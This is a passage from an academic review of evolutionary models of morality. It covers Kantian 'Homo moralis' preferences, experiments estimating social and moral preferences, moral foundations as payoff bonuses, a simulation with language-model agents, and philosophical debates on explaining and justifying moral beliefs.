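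A calculating person could do this by behaving well only when it is likely to benefit them. Heintz and colleagues give two reasons why a real preference for being a good partner might work better. The first is that people sometimes miscalculate, for example by wrongly believing that nobody is watching. If cheating gains 1 unit and discovery ends a partnership worth 20, cheating is a mistake whenever the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent, and people may not judge such chances well. The second is that vigilant partners look for the intention behind a good deed, and actually meaning well may be the surest way to convince them.

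According to this hypothesis, people judge their own conduct as a vigilant partner would, and want to think well of themselves. This could explain why they often cheat only a little. When participants in experiments report a private die roll for money, only about 2.5 per cent lie to get the maximum regardless of the roll. Others exaggerate by an amount they can justify. Heintz and colleagues argue that a preference for following norms would not by itself predict this partial cheating, since someone who had decided to break a rule might as well claim the maximum.

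Receivers in the sender-receiver simulations have no such vigilance. They can't refuse to play, and they believe either everyone or nobody, so an honest sender can't earn more trust than a liar. Partner choice, which these models leave out, could reward honesty. But it also assumes that people can read intentions fairly well, the same assumption that made visible preferences so advantageous in indirect evolution. Heintz and colleagues describe an arms race between vigilance and ways of fooling it, and whether honesty or skilled imitation would win is hard to know without a formal model.

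### Equality, efficiency and property

Kumar and colleagues wrote in their paper on groups that moral behaviours other than cooperation had received little theoretical attention. Capraro and Perc's programme also included the choice among equality, the largest total payoff and the best result for the worst-off. In the trade-off game, equality conflicts with the largest total payoff.

An evolutionary model has difficulty here because only one person acts. In a large well-mixed population, the decider's choice affects others of every type alike, so selection depends only on the decider's own payoff. In Capraro and Rand's version, selection favours the larger total because that option pays the decider 2 cents more. If both options paid the decider the same, selection would favour neither. When the recipients are relatives, selection would still tend to favour the larger total if fitness rises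 in proportion to payoff. It would be more likely to favour equality if an extra cent raised fitness more for someone who had less.

Respect for property is harder to represent. In Krupka and Weber's dictator games, giving someone $5 and leaving that person's own $5 untouched can produce the same final payoffs, so agents that respond only to payoffs treat both the same way. A model of this behaviour would need agents that also respond to who first owned the money.

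## Do people behave as the evolved preferences predict?

The models make different predictions about which preferences survive. When preferences are hidden, *Homo moralis* with κ = r survives. When selection acts on fitness but people's preferences are over money, the surviving preferences combine self-interest, Kantian concern and either altruism or spite. Experimenters can estimate people's preferences from their choices, but only in games where the rival preferences would lead to different choices.

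### A choice that separates the motives

The dictator game can't separate altruism from Kantian concern, because both can lead to the same gift. Suppose the experimenter multiplies whatever the dictator gives by m, and each player is equally likely to be the dictator. In a 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger show that an altruist gives everything if α is above 1/m, and *Homo moralis* gives everything if κ is above 1/m.

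The published study, *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024), used games in which one player moves after the other. In one trust game, the first mover can either leave each player with 30 points or invest. If the first mover invests, the second mover can keep the proceeds, so that the investor gets 10 and the second mover 90, or give some back, so that each gets 70. In another version, each gets only 50 if the second mover gives some back. Every subject decides what to do in both roles before learning which role will count.

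Suppose a subject believes that half of the others would invest and that none would give anything back. The subject's best first move depends on their preferences:

| Subject | Giving back yields 50 each | Giving back yields 70 each |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Doesn't invest | Doesn't invest |
| Inequity-averse (e = 1/2) | Doesn't invest | Doesn't invest |
| Altruist (α = 1/2) | Invests | Invests |
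| *Homo moralis* (κ = 0.3) | Doesn't invest | Invests |

Investing costs this subject 20 and gives the other player 60, so an altruist with α above 1/3 invests in both versions. An inequity-averse subject invests in neither, because investing would leave them 80 behind. The difference between 50 and 70 doesn't affect either subject, because both expect nobody to give back.

It does affect *Homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone followed the same plan for both roles. In the version with 70, the plan "invest, and give back" earns an average of 30 if the others play as the subject expects, and 70 if they follow the same plan. "Don't invest, and keep" earns 45 and 30 in those two cases. The utilities are 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 and 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 30 = 40.5, so this subject invests. In the version with 50, the best plan that includes investing has a utility of only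 39.5.

Subjects' choices also depend on their beliefs about other players. A selfish subject also invests in the version with 70 if they think more than a third of second movers would give back. Experimenters therefore ask subjects what they expect others to do and pay them for accurate predictions.

### Six formulas and one dilemma

*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) made an early comparison, using six utility functions. Two members of the team, Ernst Fehr and Jörgen Weibull, had each helped to devise one of them. Each of 96 students in Zurich chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. Players got 30 each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected, while a defector who met a cooperator got 50 and left the cooperator with 5.

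As second movers, 38 per cent of the students matched the first mover's choice, 47 per cent always defected, 9 per cent always cooperated and 6 per cent did the opposite of the first mover. Plain altruism cannot explain the students who matched, because with these payoffs answering cooperation with cooperation requires an α of at least 4/5, while answering defection with defection requires an α of at most 1/8.

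Miettinen and colleagues scored the six functions in several ways:

| Utility function | Share of students explained | Share explained minus allowance for luck | Penalised fit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequity aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Social welfare (Charness and Rabin) | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Social welfare with reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
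| *Homo moralis* | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

The first column uses the best parameters for each of the eight possible combinations of choices. This favours flexible formulas, since a formula that allowed every choice would fit every student without predicting anything. The other two columns use four groups, defined by how students replied as second movers. The middle column subtracts the share of possible beliefs with which a formula would have fitted anyway. The last column allows for random errors and penalises extra parameters.

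*Homo moralis* ranks first on the middle measure and fourth on the last, so no model is clearly best in this experiment. If everyone is assumed to have the same parameters, the best estimate of κ is zero, and *Homo moralis* does no better than self-interest.

Explaining conditional cooperation also requires implausibly high values of κ. A second mover who answers cooperation with cooperation gives up 20, or 10 when averaged over the two roles. If everyone replied this way, a cooperative first mover and their partner would each get 30 instead of an average of 27.5, a gain of 2.5. *Homo moralis* therefore returns cooperation only if 2.5κ is at least 10(1 − κ), so κ must be at least 0.8. The theorem gives a κ of only 1/2 for full siblings, and these students were strangers.

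### Estimating several motives together

A person may have more than one of these motives, and with enough choices an experimenter can estimate them together. van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 subjects in Tilburg play 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Their main formula was

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × universalised payoff − e × (how far behind) − g × (how far ahead).

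The estimates of κ, e and g for each subject are the values that made that subject's choices most likely, allowing for random errors. For 24 subjects, at least one estimate was implausibly large, so the main results cover the other 112. The median κ was 0.10 and the mean 0.13, with individual estimates from −0.16 to 0.72. The median e was 0.11 and the median g was 0.18.

Together, even these small values can change behaviour. In the donation game, someone with this formula cooperates with a cooperator if 3κ + 4g is greater than 1. At the median values, κ contributes 0.30 and g contributes 0.72, for a total of 1.02, so a person with both concerns would narrowly choose to cooperate, while a person with only one would defect. Even a person with both would defect against a defector.

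The two versions of the trust game described above were among the 18. When giving back yielded 50 each, 18 per cent of subjects invested, and when it yielded 70 each, 46 per cent did. On average, subjects also expected 31 per cent to give back in the second version, compared with 19 per cent in the first. But if 31 per cent give back, investing still earns slightly less on average than the 30 points from not investing, so self-interest and average expectations cannot explain the increase in investment. Some subjects may have been more optimistic than the average, which is why the estimates use each person's own stated beliefs.

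van Leeuwen and Alger also sorted subjects into a few types with common parameters. With either two or three types, every type had a positive κ, combined with a dislike of being behind, of being ahead or of both. Including κ substantially improved the fit. When they added reciprocity, the estimates of e and g changed but κ hardly did. In the 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger report that formulas with both κ and social preferences also predicted choices left out of the estimation better than any formula without κ. The improvement from adding κ was similar in size to that from adding inequity aversion, altruism or reciprocity.

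This is better evidence for a Kantian concern than the Zurich comparison, because it comes from many choices per person and allows for more than one motive. The exact numbers are less certain. When the 2021 draft used the same experiment but accounted for each subject's attitude to risk, the median κ was 0.18. The median g fell to −0.06, so the typical subject seemed to slightly like being ahead rather than dislike it.

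### Reminding people that they could have been the other player

Universalising requires people to imagine the roles reversed, so reminding them that the roles could have been reversed should strengthen any Kantian concern they have. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, tested this with 453 participants in Toulouse. Each made 40 choices between leaving two people's money unchanged and an option in which the chooser, who was always the richer of the two, gained G and the other person lost L. About half of the participants made 20 choices knowing that they were the chooser and 20 before learning their role. The others made all 40 without knowing their role. About half of the choices were worded neutrally, and the rest described the selfish option as selling a defective good.

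Someone who never thinks about the other role takes the selfish option if G is at least g(G + L), while someone who does think about it takes the option only if G − κL is at least g(G + L). In one of the choices, the chooser could gain G = 50 by making the other person lose L = 140. With g = 0.1 and κ = 0.25, the threshold g(G + L) is 19. A participant who never thinks about the other role takes the money because 50 is above 19, and one who does think about it leaves the money because G − κL is only 15.

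Participants became less selfish when they didn't know their role. The same people chose the selfish option less often than when they knew their role, by 15 percentage points under neutral wording and 19 points under market wording. Comparing different people gave a similar effect under market wording (18 points) but a smaller and statistically weaker one under neutral wording (7 points).

For participants who changed at least one choice between the two conditions, the estimated κ was 0.26 under neutral wording and 0.23 under market wording. Leaving out participants who never changed a choice may raise these estimates, since those participants showed no sign of a Kantian concern, but Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe report qualitatively similar results for the full sample. They also point out a downward bias. Their estimates assume that participants who know their role never imagine having the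 other one, so any Kantian restraint in that condition counts as dislike of being ahead.

All participants in the experiment had an equal chance of either role, whether or not the instructions mentioned it. In the model, a *Homo moralis* who fully understood this would make the same choice in both conditions. The difference between conditions therefore depends on attention, which the theorem leaves out, and κ in this experiment partly measures how strongly people respond to a reminder.

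The estimated g also varied with wording, from 0.19 under neutral wording to 0.10 under market wording, while the change in κ was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that market language weakens concern about inequality more than it weakens universalising, but the formula doesn't explain the effect. The g and κ terms depend only on money, which was the same under either wording, so the formula with fixed parameters predicts no difference.

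### Why two kinds of people reject low offers

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, applied nearly the same formula to the ultimatum game. They leave out g, citing an estimate from the Tilburg data in which the typical subject is indifferent to being ahead. If the sum is one unit and money counts at face value, accepting a share s gives a responder

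(1 − κ)s − e(1 − 2s),

and rejecting it gives 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below

e/(1 − κ + 2e).

At κ = 0, this is Fehr and Schmidt's threshold. If e is zero, the threshold is zero for any κ below 1, so a purely Kantian responder accepts every positive offer. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call e "spite", though it means only a dislike of being behind, and they prove that a responder rejects some positive offers if and only if e is positive. When e is positive, moral concern raises the threshold. With e = 0.2, a responder rejects shares below 14 per cent at κ = 0 and below 22 per cent at κ = 0.5.

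κ makes rejections more common, even though the concern it represents never causes one by itself, because it reduces the weight on the responder's payoff but not on their dislike of being behind. Money therefore compensates less for an unequal split. If a modeller reduced both weights by the same proportion, κ would drop out of the threshold. The effect therefore comes from how the formula combines the motives, and it is small at the values measured in Tilburg. With the median e of 0.11, a κ of 0.10 raises the threshold only from 9.0 to 9.8 per cent.

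The universalised payoff itself matters only to responders who would reject an offer as low as the one they would make, because if everyone behaved as they do, every pair would end up with nothing. A high enough κ therefore stops people from demanding more than they would offer. This agrees with Çelen and colleagues' 2017 finding that responders are more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made.

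In 2014 Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that two very different groups set high thresholds: people who gave half in a dictator game and people who gave nothing. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that the generous group combines a strong Kantian concern with a mild dislike of being behind, while the others have a stronger dislike of being behind and a weaker Kantian concern. To check this, they estimated three types from the choices of 96 Tilburg subjects, this time including g, and calculated what each type would do in the two games:

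| Share of subjects | e | g | κ | Predicted gift as dictator | Predicted rejection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

The first and third types both reject some offers, but only the first gives generously. The predicted rejection thresholds are tiny, whereas the average threshold in the 2014 study was about a third of the sum. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe present the exercise as qualitative, and thresholds this small cannot explain most observed rejections.

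A Kantian concern also isn't needed to explain the two kinds of rejecters. Their estimates of κ are similar, but g is positive for one type and negative for the other. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, two people can have the same e and reject the same offers, but as dictators one gives half because their g is above 1/2, and the other gives nothing because their g is below 1/2.

Another account treats rejection as a moral act. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara reported in 2025 that people with higher thresholds also scored higher on two measures of morality, the trade-off game and a questionnaire. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe count this as support for their amplifying effect. The result fits the moral preference hypothesis at least as well. Spite is necessary for rejection only in a model that includes no other reason to turn down money. If the formula includes a personal norm, someone rejects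 a share s whenever μ × [P(reject) − P(accept)] is greater than s, even if they don't mind being behind.

Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by finding people whose choices in other games show no dislike of being behind. If rejection comes from spite, these people should accept every positive offer, but if it comes from a belief that accepting would be wrong, some of them should still refuse. Existing evidence on wording favours the moral account, because responders' willingness to reject changed with the name of the act even though the payoffs stayed the same.

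### A moral concern or a mistaken belief?

A positive κ may reflect a player's beliefs rather than morality. Suppose a selfish player believes that the other player will choose the same strategy as they do with probability κ. Their expected payoff is then (1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x), which is the utility of *Homo moralis*.

People do tend to expect others to behave like them. In Zurich, students who answered cooperation with cooperation expected 67 per cent of second movers to do the same, while students who always defected expected 35 per cent to do so. The true figure was 47 per cent. Miettinen and colleagues estimated that a student's own behaviour influenced their expectations about half as much as the true rate of cooperation did.

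van Leeuwen and Alger reply that such a bias would affect a subject's stated beliefs, which they use to calculate the expected payoff in the first part of the formula. This deals with the simplest form of the problem, provided that people report their beliefs accurately. Subjects in both experiments stated their beliefs after choosing, however, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. The method also cannot detect magical thinking, the belief that one's own choice makes others more likely to choose the same. Each subject gave one expectation for each decision by the other player. To detect magical thinking, experimenters would have to ask what the subject expected after each choice that the subject might make.

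Mistaken beliefs can't explain every sacrifice people make. The clearest exception is a second mover who cooperates after seeing the first mover cooperate, and so doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. But a dislike of being ahead can explain that choice without any Kantian concern, so it is weak evidence for κ.

### What would connect the preference to selection?

If the estimates are right, many people behave as if they had a moderate Kantian concern, but the model's good fit to their choices doesn't show where that concern came from. Selection could have produced it, or people could have learned it from parents, from a religion or by thinking about fairness. Their choices in the laboratory would look the same either way.

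The estimates also do not fit the theorem in its simplest form. Experimenters match strangers at random, which makes r zero, yet the typical κ was between 0.10 and 0.26. Alger and Weibull suggest that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. This would explain the difference, but κ should then equal the assortativity of everyday encounters, which these experiments did not measure. Without that measurement, almost any κ can be matched to some r afterwards. For example, r would be 0.25 for half-siblings, or for business partners if a quarter of partnerships were between former schoolmates.

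Differences between people are another difficulty. The theorem implies that all types in a stable population behave alike, but the Tilburg types did not. Part of the spread in individual estimates is surely noise, since each rests on 18 games. People may also have grown up with different degrees of assortativity. But if each person can have their own r, the theorem predicts very little until someone measures it.

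A stronger test would therefore first calculate r from family, migration or school records in several communities, and then estimate κ in games between members of the same community. The theorem predicts a higher κ where fewer people move away and where more of them learned their values from the same sources. If κ were unrelated to r across many communities, that would be strong evidence against the evolutionary explanation, even if *Homo moralis* fitted the choices within each community well.

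Differences in local production offer a second test. When relatives can see each other's preferences, the stable degree of altruism is higher if their efforts reinforce each other than if they substitute for each other. Families who depend on joint hunting should therefore be more altruistic than equally related families whose members can easily do each other's work. Alger conjectures such a difference between Arctic whaling and farming communities, which researchers could test by estimating α in both.

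Even a clear correlation could be the result of ordinary learning, because people who hunt together have daily reasons to be generous. Descendants of families who changed their way of life would be especially useful for distinguishing learning from inheritance. Recent learning would be the better explanation if their preferences matched their present work, while a match with the work of earlier generations would suggest inheritance. That match wouldn't show whether the preferences had passed through genes or upbringing, both of which the theorem covers.

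Such studies would need to estimate κ and social preferences separately. Economists have already compared behaviour in communities with more and less exposure to markets, but a difference in generosity could come from a difference in κ or in social preferences. In Toulouse, market wording roughly halved the estimated dislike of being ahead but left κ almost the same.

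## How much of morality can these models represent and explain?

Most of the models above deal with one moral concern at a time, such as generosity, fairness or honesty. People also praise courage, condemn theft, defer to their elders and feel disgust at acts that harm nobody. Two projects try to cover more of this range. One matches moral rules to types of game, and the other turns moral principles into changes to the payoffs.

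### Seven rules and their games

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. They use "cooperation" for any interaction from which both sides can gain, so the prisoner's dilemma is only one case. Two rivals of unequal strength, for example, both do better if the weaker gives way than if they fight. The theory links seven problems to seven moral rules, which Curry and colleagues looked for in the ethnographic records of 60 societies:

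| Problem | Moral rule | Societies where the rule appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Help your family | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Be loyal to your group | 44 |
| Exchanging favours when either side could cheat | Return favours | 43 |
| Settling a contest by displaying strength | Be brave | 32 |
| Settling a contest by giving way | Respect superiors | 35 |
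| Dividing a disputed resource | Divide fairly | 9 |
| Wanting what someone else already holds | Respect property | 54 |

The records contained 962 moral judgements about these behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance.

This is good evidence against the view that societies vary without limit in what they praise. But the near-perfect score is partly due to the method, because the coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive judgement. The low figure for fairness is also partly due to the coding, which excluded general sharing and counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the rules, although they had the impression that family came before group in some places and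 after it in others.

In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people moralise behaviour that has little to do with cooperation, such as sexual conduct and the treatment of the dead. To show that morality is cooperation, researchers would have to explain these cases too. Bloom also asked why people see cooperation as a duty instead of simply liking it, as they like ice cream.

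It is especially hard to judge how much of morality these models represent and explain when the rules benefit the people who follow them. Salahshour notes that loyalty, courage and deference often don't conflict with self-interest. A weaker rival who defers to a stronger one avoids a beating, so the game explains the behaviour without needing a sense of obligation.

### Five principles as payoff bonuses

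The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Separate and unequal* describes a newer version that has six foundations because it separates equal treatment from reward in proportion to contribution. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) expresses the original five as formulas and examines which of them selection would preserve.

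In their model, two players meet at random, see each other's moral principles and play a game with two choices. Each player tries to maximise its payoff plus a moral bonus. When the other player cooperates, one of the two choices earns a bonus of x, and when the other defects, one of them earns a bonus of y. The five principles differ in which choices earn the bonus. In the definitions below, the "right" action is the one that would give the highest payoff if both players took it. The last two columns apply the definitions to the donation game:

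| Principle | What earns the bonus | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Making the other player as well off as possible | Cooperating | Cooperating |
| Fairness | Making the payoffs as equal as possible | Cooperating | Defecting |
| Loyalty | Helping a player who takes the right action and harming one who doesn't | Cooperating | Defecting |
| Authority | Getting as far ahead of the other player as possible | Defecting | Defecting |
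| Sanctity | Taking the right action whatever the other player does | Cooperating | Cooperating |

To a fair-minded player facing a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + x and defecting is worth 3. If x is 0.5, fair-minded players defect against each other and earn 0, so mutants who recognise one another and cooperate can invade. If x is 1.5 and y is 0, fair-minded players cooperate with anyone whose probability of cooperating is above 2/3. A mutant who cooperates 80 per cent of the time then earns an average of 2.2 against them, while they earn 2 against each other, so the mutant spreads.

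Only x = 1 avoids both problems. Fair-minded players are then willing to cooperate with each other, but they defect against anyone who might defect. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this corresponds to g = 1/4. Avataneo and colleagues prove that in any prisoner's dilemma, x must equal the gain from defecting against a cooperator. In the donation game, that gain is the cost of cooperating, so if the cost rose to 1.1, x would have to rise to 1.1. Any human motive is unlikely to be so finely adjusted.

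Care, loyalty and sanctity are also stable in the donation game when x is 1, provided that y is below 1 for care and sanctity, whose holders would otherwise cooperate with defectors. Authority can't support cooperation here because it rewards only defection. "Stable" has a weaker meaning in this model than in most of the models above. It means that no mutant can do better than the residents, but a mutant that does equally well may drift in.

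### Do people need all five?

Avataneo and colleagues prove that, apart from a few special cases, the five principles can produce every stable preference in games with two players and two choices. Two principles would be enough, because nearly all stable preferences either reward cooperation whatever the other player does or reward cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. Sanctity produces the first kind and fairness the second. Care and loyalty would also be enough, because the form each takes depends on the game, and together they cover both kinds.

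Fairness and loyalty are the only two preferences that are stable in every game that has a stable preference, so a planner who wanted people to learn a single principle could choose either. The others fail in the snowdrift game, where if one driver refuses to shovel, the other does best to shovel alone. A mutant who never shovels can therefore exploit everyone. Fairness and loyalty can prevent this by rewarding people for refusing to help someone who won't help them.

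In the prisoner's dilemma and games like snowdrift, moral principles can raise welfare above what selfish players would achieve. In the other games, the best equilibrium for selfish players already has the highest total payoff. Avataneo and colleagues use the term "moral overdrive" for a principle that remains stable however large its bonus becomes. This is possible in the stag hunt, where players who would hunt stag whatever the payoffs earn 3 among themselves, while a mutant who hunts hare earns 2. In the donation game, defectors exploit anyone who would cooperate whatever the payoffs. Avataneo and colleagues prove that no principle that raises welfare is stable at every bonus size.

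They also conclude that evolution allows moral pluralism, in which people with different principles coexist. In the donation game, however, the four stable principles differ only in name. Each makes a player willing to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate and with no one else, so an observer could not tell a caring player from a loyal one. Any two of the principles lead to different behaviour in some game, but people would have to play several games for the difference to show.

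The definitions leave out much of what the words usually mean. Loyalty involves no group, authority is a wish to be ahead and includes no respect for rank, and sanctity has nothing to do with purity or disgust. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and attribute them to the simplicity of the games. The results also depend on players seeing each other's principles. If each player usually sees the other's principle but sometimes independently fails to, no preference is stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

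The model predicts more sanctity and less care in market economies, and Avataneo and colleagues find both patterns in the World Values Survey. But they measure sanctity by whether people rank goals such as democracy and free speech above low prices and law and order. That ranking could easily reflect a country's wealth or politics, so the correlation is weak support for the theory.

### Agents that reason in words

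A bonus in a payoff table doesn't capture how people remember, discuss and misjudge one another. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to include these behaviors in *Why Are We Moral?* by simulating a hunter-gatherer society whose members were run by a language model, an AI system that produces text. The agents gather plants or hunt to stay alive. Hunting is riskier but brings more food, and it succeeds more often in groups. Agents can also talk, share, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' moral type without mutation.

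The researchers instruct each agent to follow one of four types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who show similar moral concern, and universal agents about everyone. Each run begins with two agents of each type. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
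|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents succeeded in the last setting because judging others is difficult. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and shunned them, while universal agents didn't have to judge anyone because they helped everyone. This mechanism is plausible, and it would not have been apparent from a payoff table.

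The broader conclusions are less secure. Zhou and colleagues write that universal agents lead when judging others is difficult, including when there is less time to talk, but reciprocal agents survived more often when time to talk was short. They also describe selfishness as strongly disfavoured everywhere, but selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones when food was plentiful. With only four or eight runs per setting and two starting agents of each type, chance could explain many of these differences.

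Kin-focused agents also dominated most often when the baseline simulation was run with two other language models. A separate language model inferred agents' types from their behaviour with 89 per cent accuracy. This confirms that the agents followed their instructions, but not that people with the same concerns would act as they did.

Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about what selfish people do. When food was scarce in the simulations, some selfish agents attacked each other because they expected no help from other selfish agents. They may have worked this out from their situation or repeated a plot from those stories. Before using such agents as stand-ins for people, researchers would have to compare the agents' choices with those of people in similar situations. Until then, the simulations are better for suggesting mechanisms to examine one at a time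 in simpler models than for estimating which type of person would survive.

### Behaviour, motives and judgements

Volkov reviews criticisms by philosophers who would object that none of these models yet explains morality. Philip Kitcher argues that morality includes a "superstructure" of concepts and attitudes as well as unselfish behaviour. Justin D'Arms objected in 2000 that models of fair division seem to make guilt unnecessary, because greedy people who lose money only need to notice the loss to change their demands.

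J. McKenzie Alexander, who had worked with Skyrms on the lattice model of fair division, came to doubt that any evolutionary game could explain morality. However much psychology a modeller adds, a critic can still read the model as being only about behaviour. "We want an account of why people really punish," he wrote in 2007. Volkov illustrates the worry with an imaginary society whose members remind themselves every morning to punish unfairness because doing so has worked. The models fit these people as well as they fit moral people, who behave the same way, but the members of this society are only following an expedient rule.

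Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that selection for helping doesn't show which motive evolved. A parent may help a crying child out of concern for the child or to end the parent's own distress. Sober and Wilson still thought direct concern was more likely to evolve, at least alongside the selfish motive, because it is more reliable. A parent who wants only to avoid distress must feel distress and believe that helping will relieve it, and either step can fail. This argument depends on facts about minds that a payoff table doesn't contain.

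Moral judgement is harder still to represent. O'Connor describes a study in which most Amish children said that working on Sunday would be acceptable if God allowed it, but didn't say the same of stealing. They treated the rule against stealing as binding whatever anyone said. A moral term in a utility function can represent how strongly a child wants to avoid each act, but not this difference between the two rules.

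A model could still help explain why people make such judgements if the judgements affect behaviour. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, for example, suggests that seeing a rule as binding on everyone helps people coordinate, because those who hold others to it also have a reason to follow it. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) applies evolutionary game theory to another feature of moral thought, its reliance on inflexible rules.

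### Guilt and anger in the models

O'Connor recommends connecting evolutionary models to motives by combining the models with psychological evidence. Researchers should choose a trait that people are known to have, find out what it makes them do, model how that behaviour could evolve, and then check the model against further evidence. This procedure can help explain an existing emotion, but it can't predict which emotions will evolve.

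Guilt is O'Connor's main example. It makes people apologise, accept punishment and repair damage, which all seem to put them at a disadvantage. If two people play the donation game repeatedly and each answers defection with defection, a single mistake can start a long series of retaliations. An apology can end the series, but if apologies require no sacrifice, a cheat can apologise and then defect again.

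An apology that requires a sacrifice can distinguish people who mean to cooperate from cheats. Suppose apologising lowers a person's payoff by 5, and ten rounds remain. Someone who means to cooperate gains 20 from the restored relationship, a net gain of 15. A cheat who defects in the next round gains 3 and loses the partner again, a net loss of 2. Guilt could therefore have evolved because it makes people willing to offer apologies that cheats would find unprofitable.

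An alternative theory is that guilt evolved as a visible sign of good intentions. O'Connor points out that guilt has no standard facial expression or posture, which counts against this theory as the whole explanation. But if expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy, a smaller sacrifice is enough, and guilt evolves more easily. The model doesn't prove that guilt evolved this way, but it shows which version of the explanation is consistent and connects the emotion to behaviour that researchers can observe.

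Volkov responds to Alexander more directly by choosing a definition of morality that a model can represent. Volkov adopts emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Many psychologists define an emotion by its function, meaning what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do. Anger, for example, responds to unfair treatment and inclines people to correct the offender.

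Volkov simulates 200 agents, some of which can feel anger, playing a prisoner's dilemma on a network. In one version, an exploited cooperator earns 1 and the defector earns 4. An angry cooperator loses 0.1 from being wronged. If it punishes the defector, it loses another 0.5 but gains 1.5 in satisfaction, and it reduces the defector's payoff by 2. The cooperator then ends up with 1.9 and the defector with 2. Anger makes punishment more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

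In some runs every surviving agent is capable of anger, although some defect. Volkov counts such a population as moral in the emotionist sense, in which being moral means having the motive. This fits ordinary judgements better than counting good deeds. For example, people may feel intense guilt when a dictatorship forces them to inform on their neighbours, and it would be wrong to conclude from their behaviour that they have no morality.

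Volkov calls the model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger and offers it only as a proof of concept. The satisfaction of punishing seems to count towards the payoffs that decide which type spreads, which would weaken any conclusion about evolution. Without the emotional gains and losses, the cooperator that punishes would have 0.5, less than the 1 it would have kept by doing nothing, so the model partly assumes that anger is rewarded. Models of indirect evolution avoid this by leaving such feelings out of the payoffs that drive selection.

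The proposal answers the claim that no evolutionary game can represent a moral motive, because a model can include a state that influences choices without determining them, and can track whether that state spreads. The proposal leaves out what anger feels like, as Volkov admits, and it covers moral judgement only if judgements are closely tied to emotions. Someone who thinks morality consists mainly of reasons and principles will still find that the proposal omits the central part of morality.

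### Explaining a belief and justifying it

Even a complete explanation of why people hold a moral view would not show that the view is correct. Le Pargneux distinguishes descriptive theories of how moral thinking works from normative theories of what people ought to do. The evolutionary models are descriptive. In the shared lake example, selection favours mild spite, but that is no reason to think spite is right. A mixture of greedy and modest players can also be stable without being just.

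Some philosophers try to build a normative theory from similar ideas. David Gauthier argued that self-interested people have reason to accept moral constraints, because others will exclude those who don't from beneficial cooperation. His argument resembles the models in which visible preferences survive because they improve how others treat their holders. But it also needs the premise that morality rests on what is rational for each individual. Someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong even if it benefited the cruel person will reject that premise, and no simulation can settle the disagreement.

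Evolution might also count against moral beliefs. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street presented a dilemma for moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If natural selection has strongly shaped people's values, realists must say how selection relates to these truths. If they say it is unrelated, people's values would be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. If they say selection favoured people who could detect the truths, they are making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation, which is that certain values made people act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, not that nothing matters.

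In an important reply, David Enoch argues that people's values could match the moral truth even if people don't detect it. Suppose survival is generally good. Selection makes people value what helps them survive, so they will tend to value something that really is good. Critics object that this assumes a moral truth in order to defend moral knowledge. Defenders answer that people can't justify any way of forming beliefs, including eyesight, without relying on some beliefs they already have.

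The models give Street's argument limited support. They contain no variable for moral truth, and the preferences that survive depend on payoffs, on who meets whom and on what people can observe. For example, when k changes from −1/2 to +1/2, the stable attitude towards a stranger changes from spite to altruism. This illustrates how selection could produce values whether or not they were true. But it isn't evidence that moral truths don't exist, because the modellers left them out.

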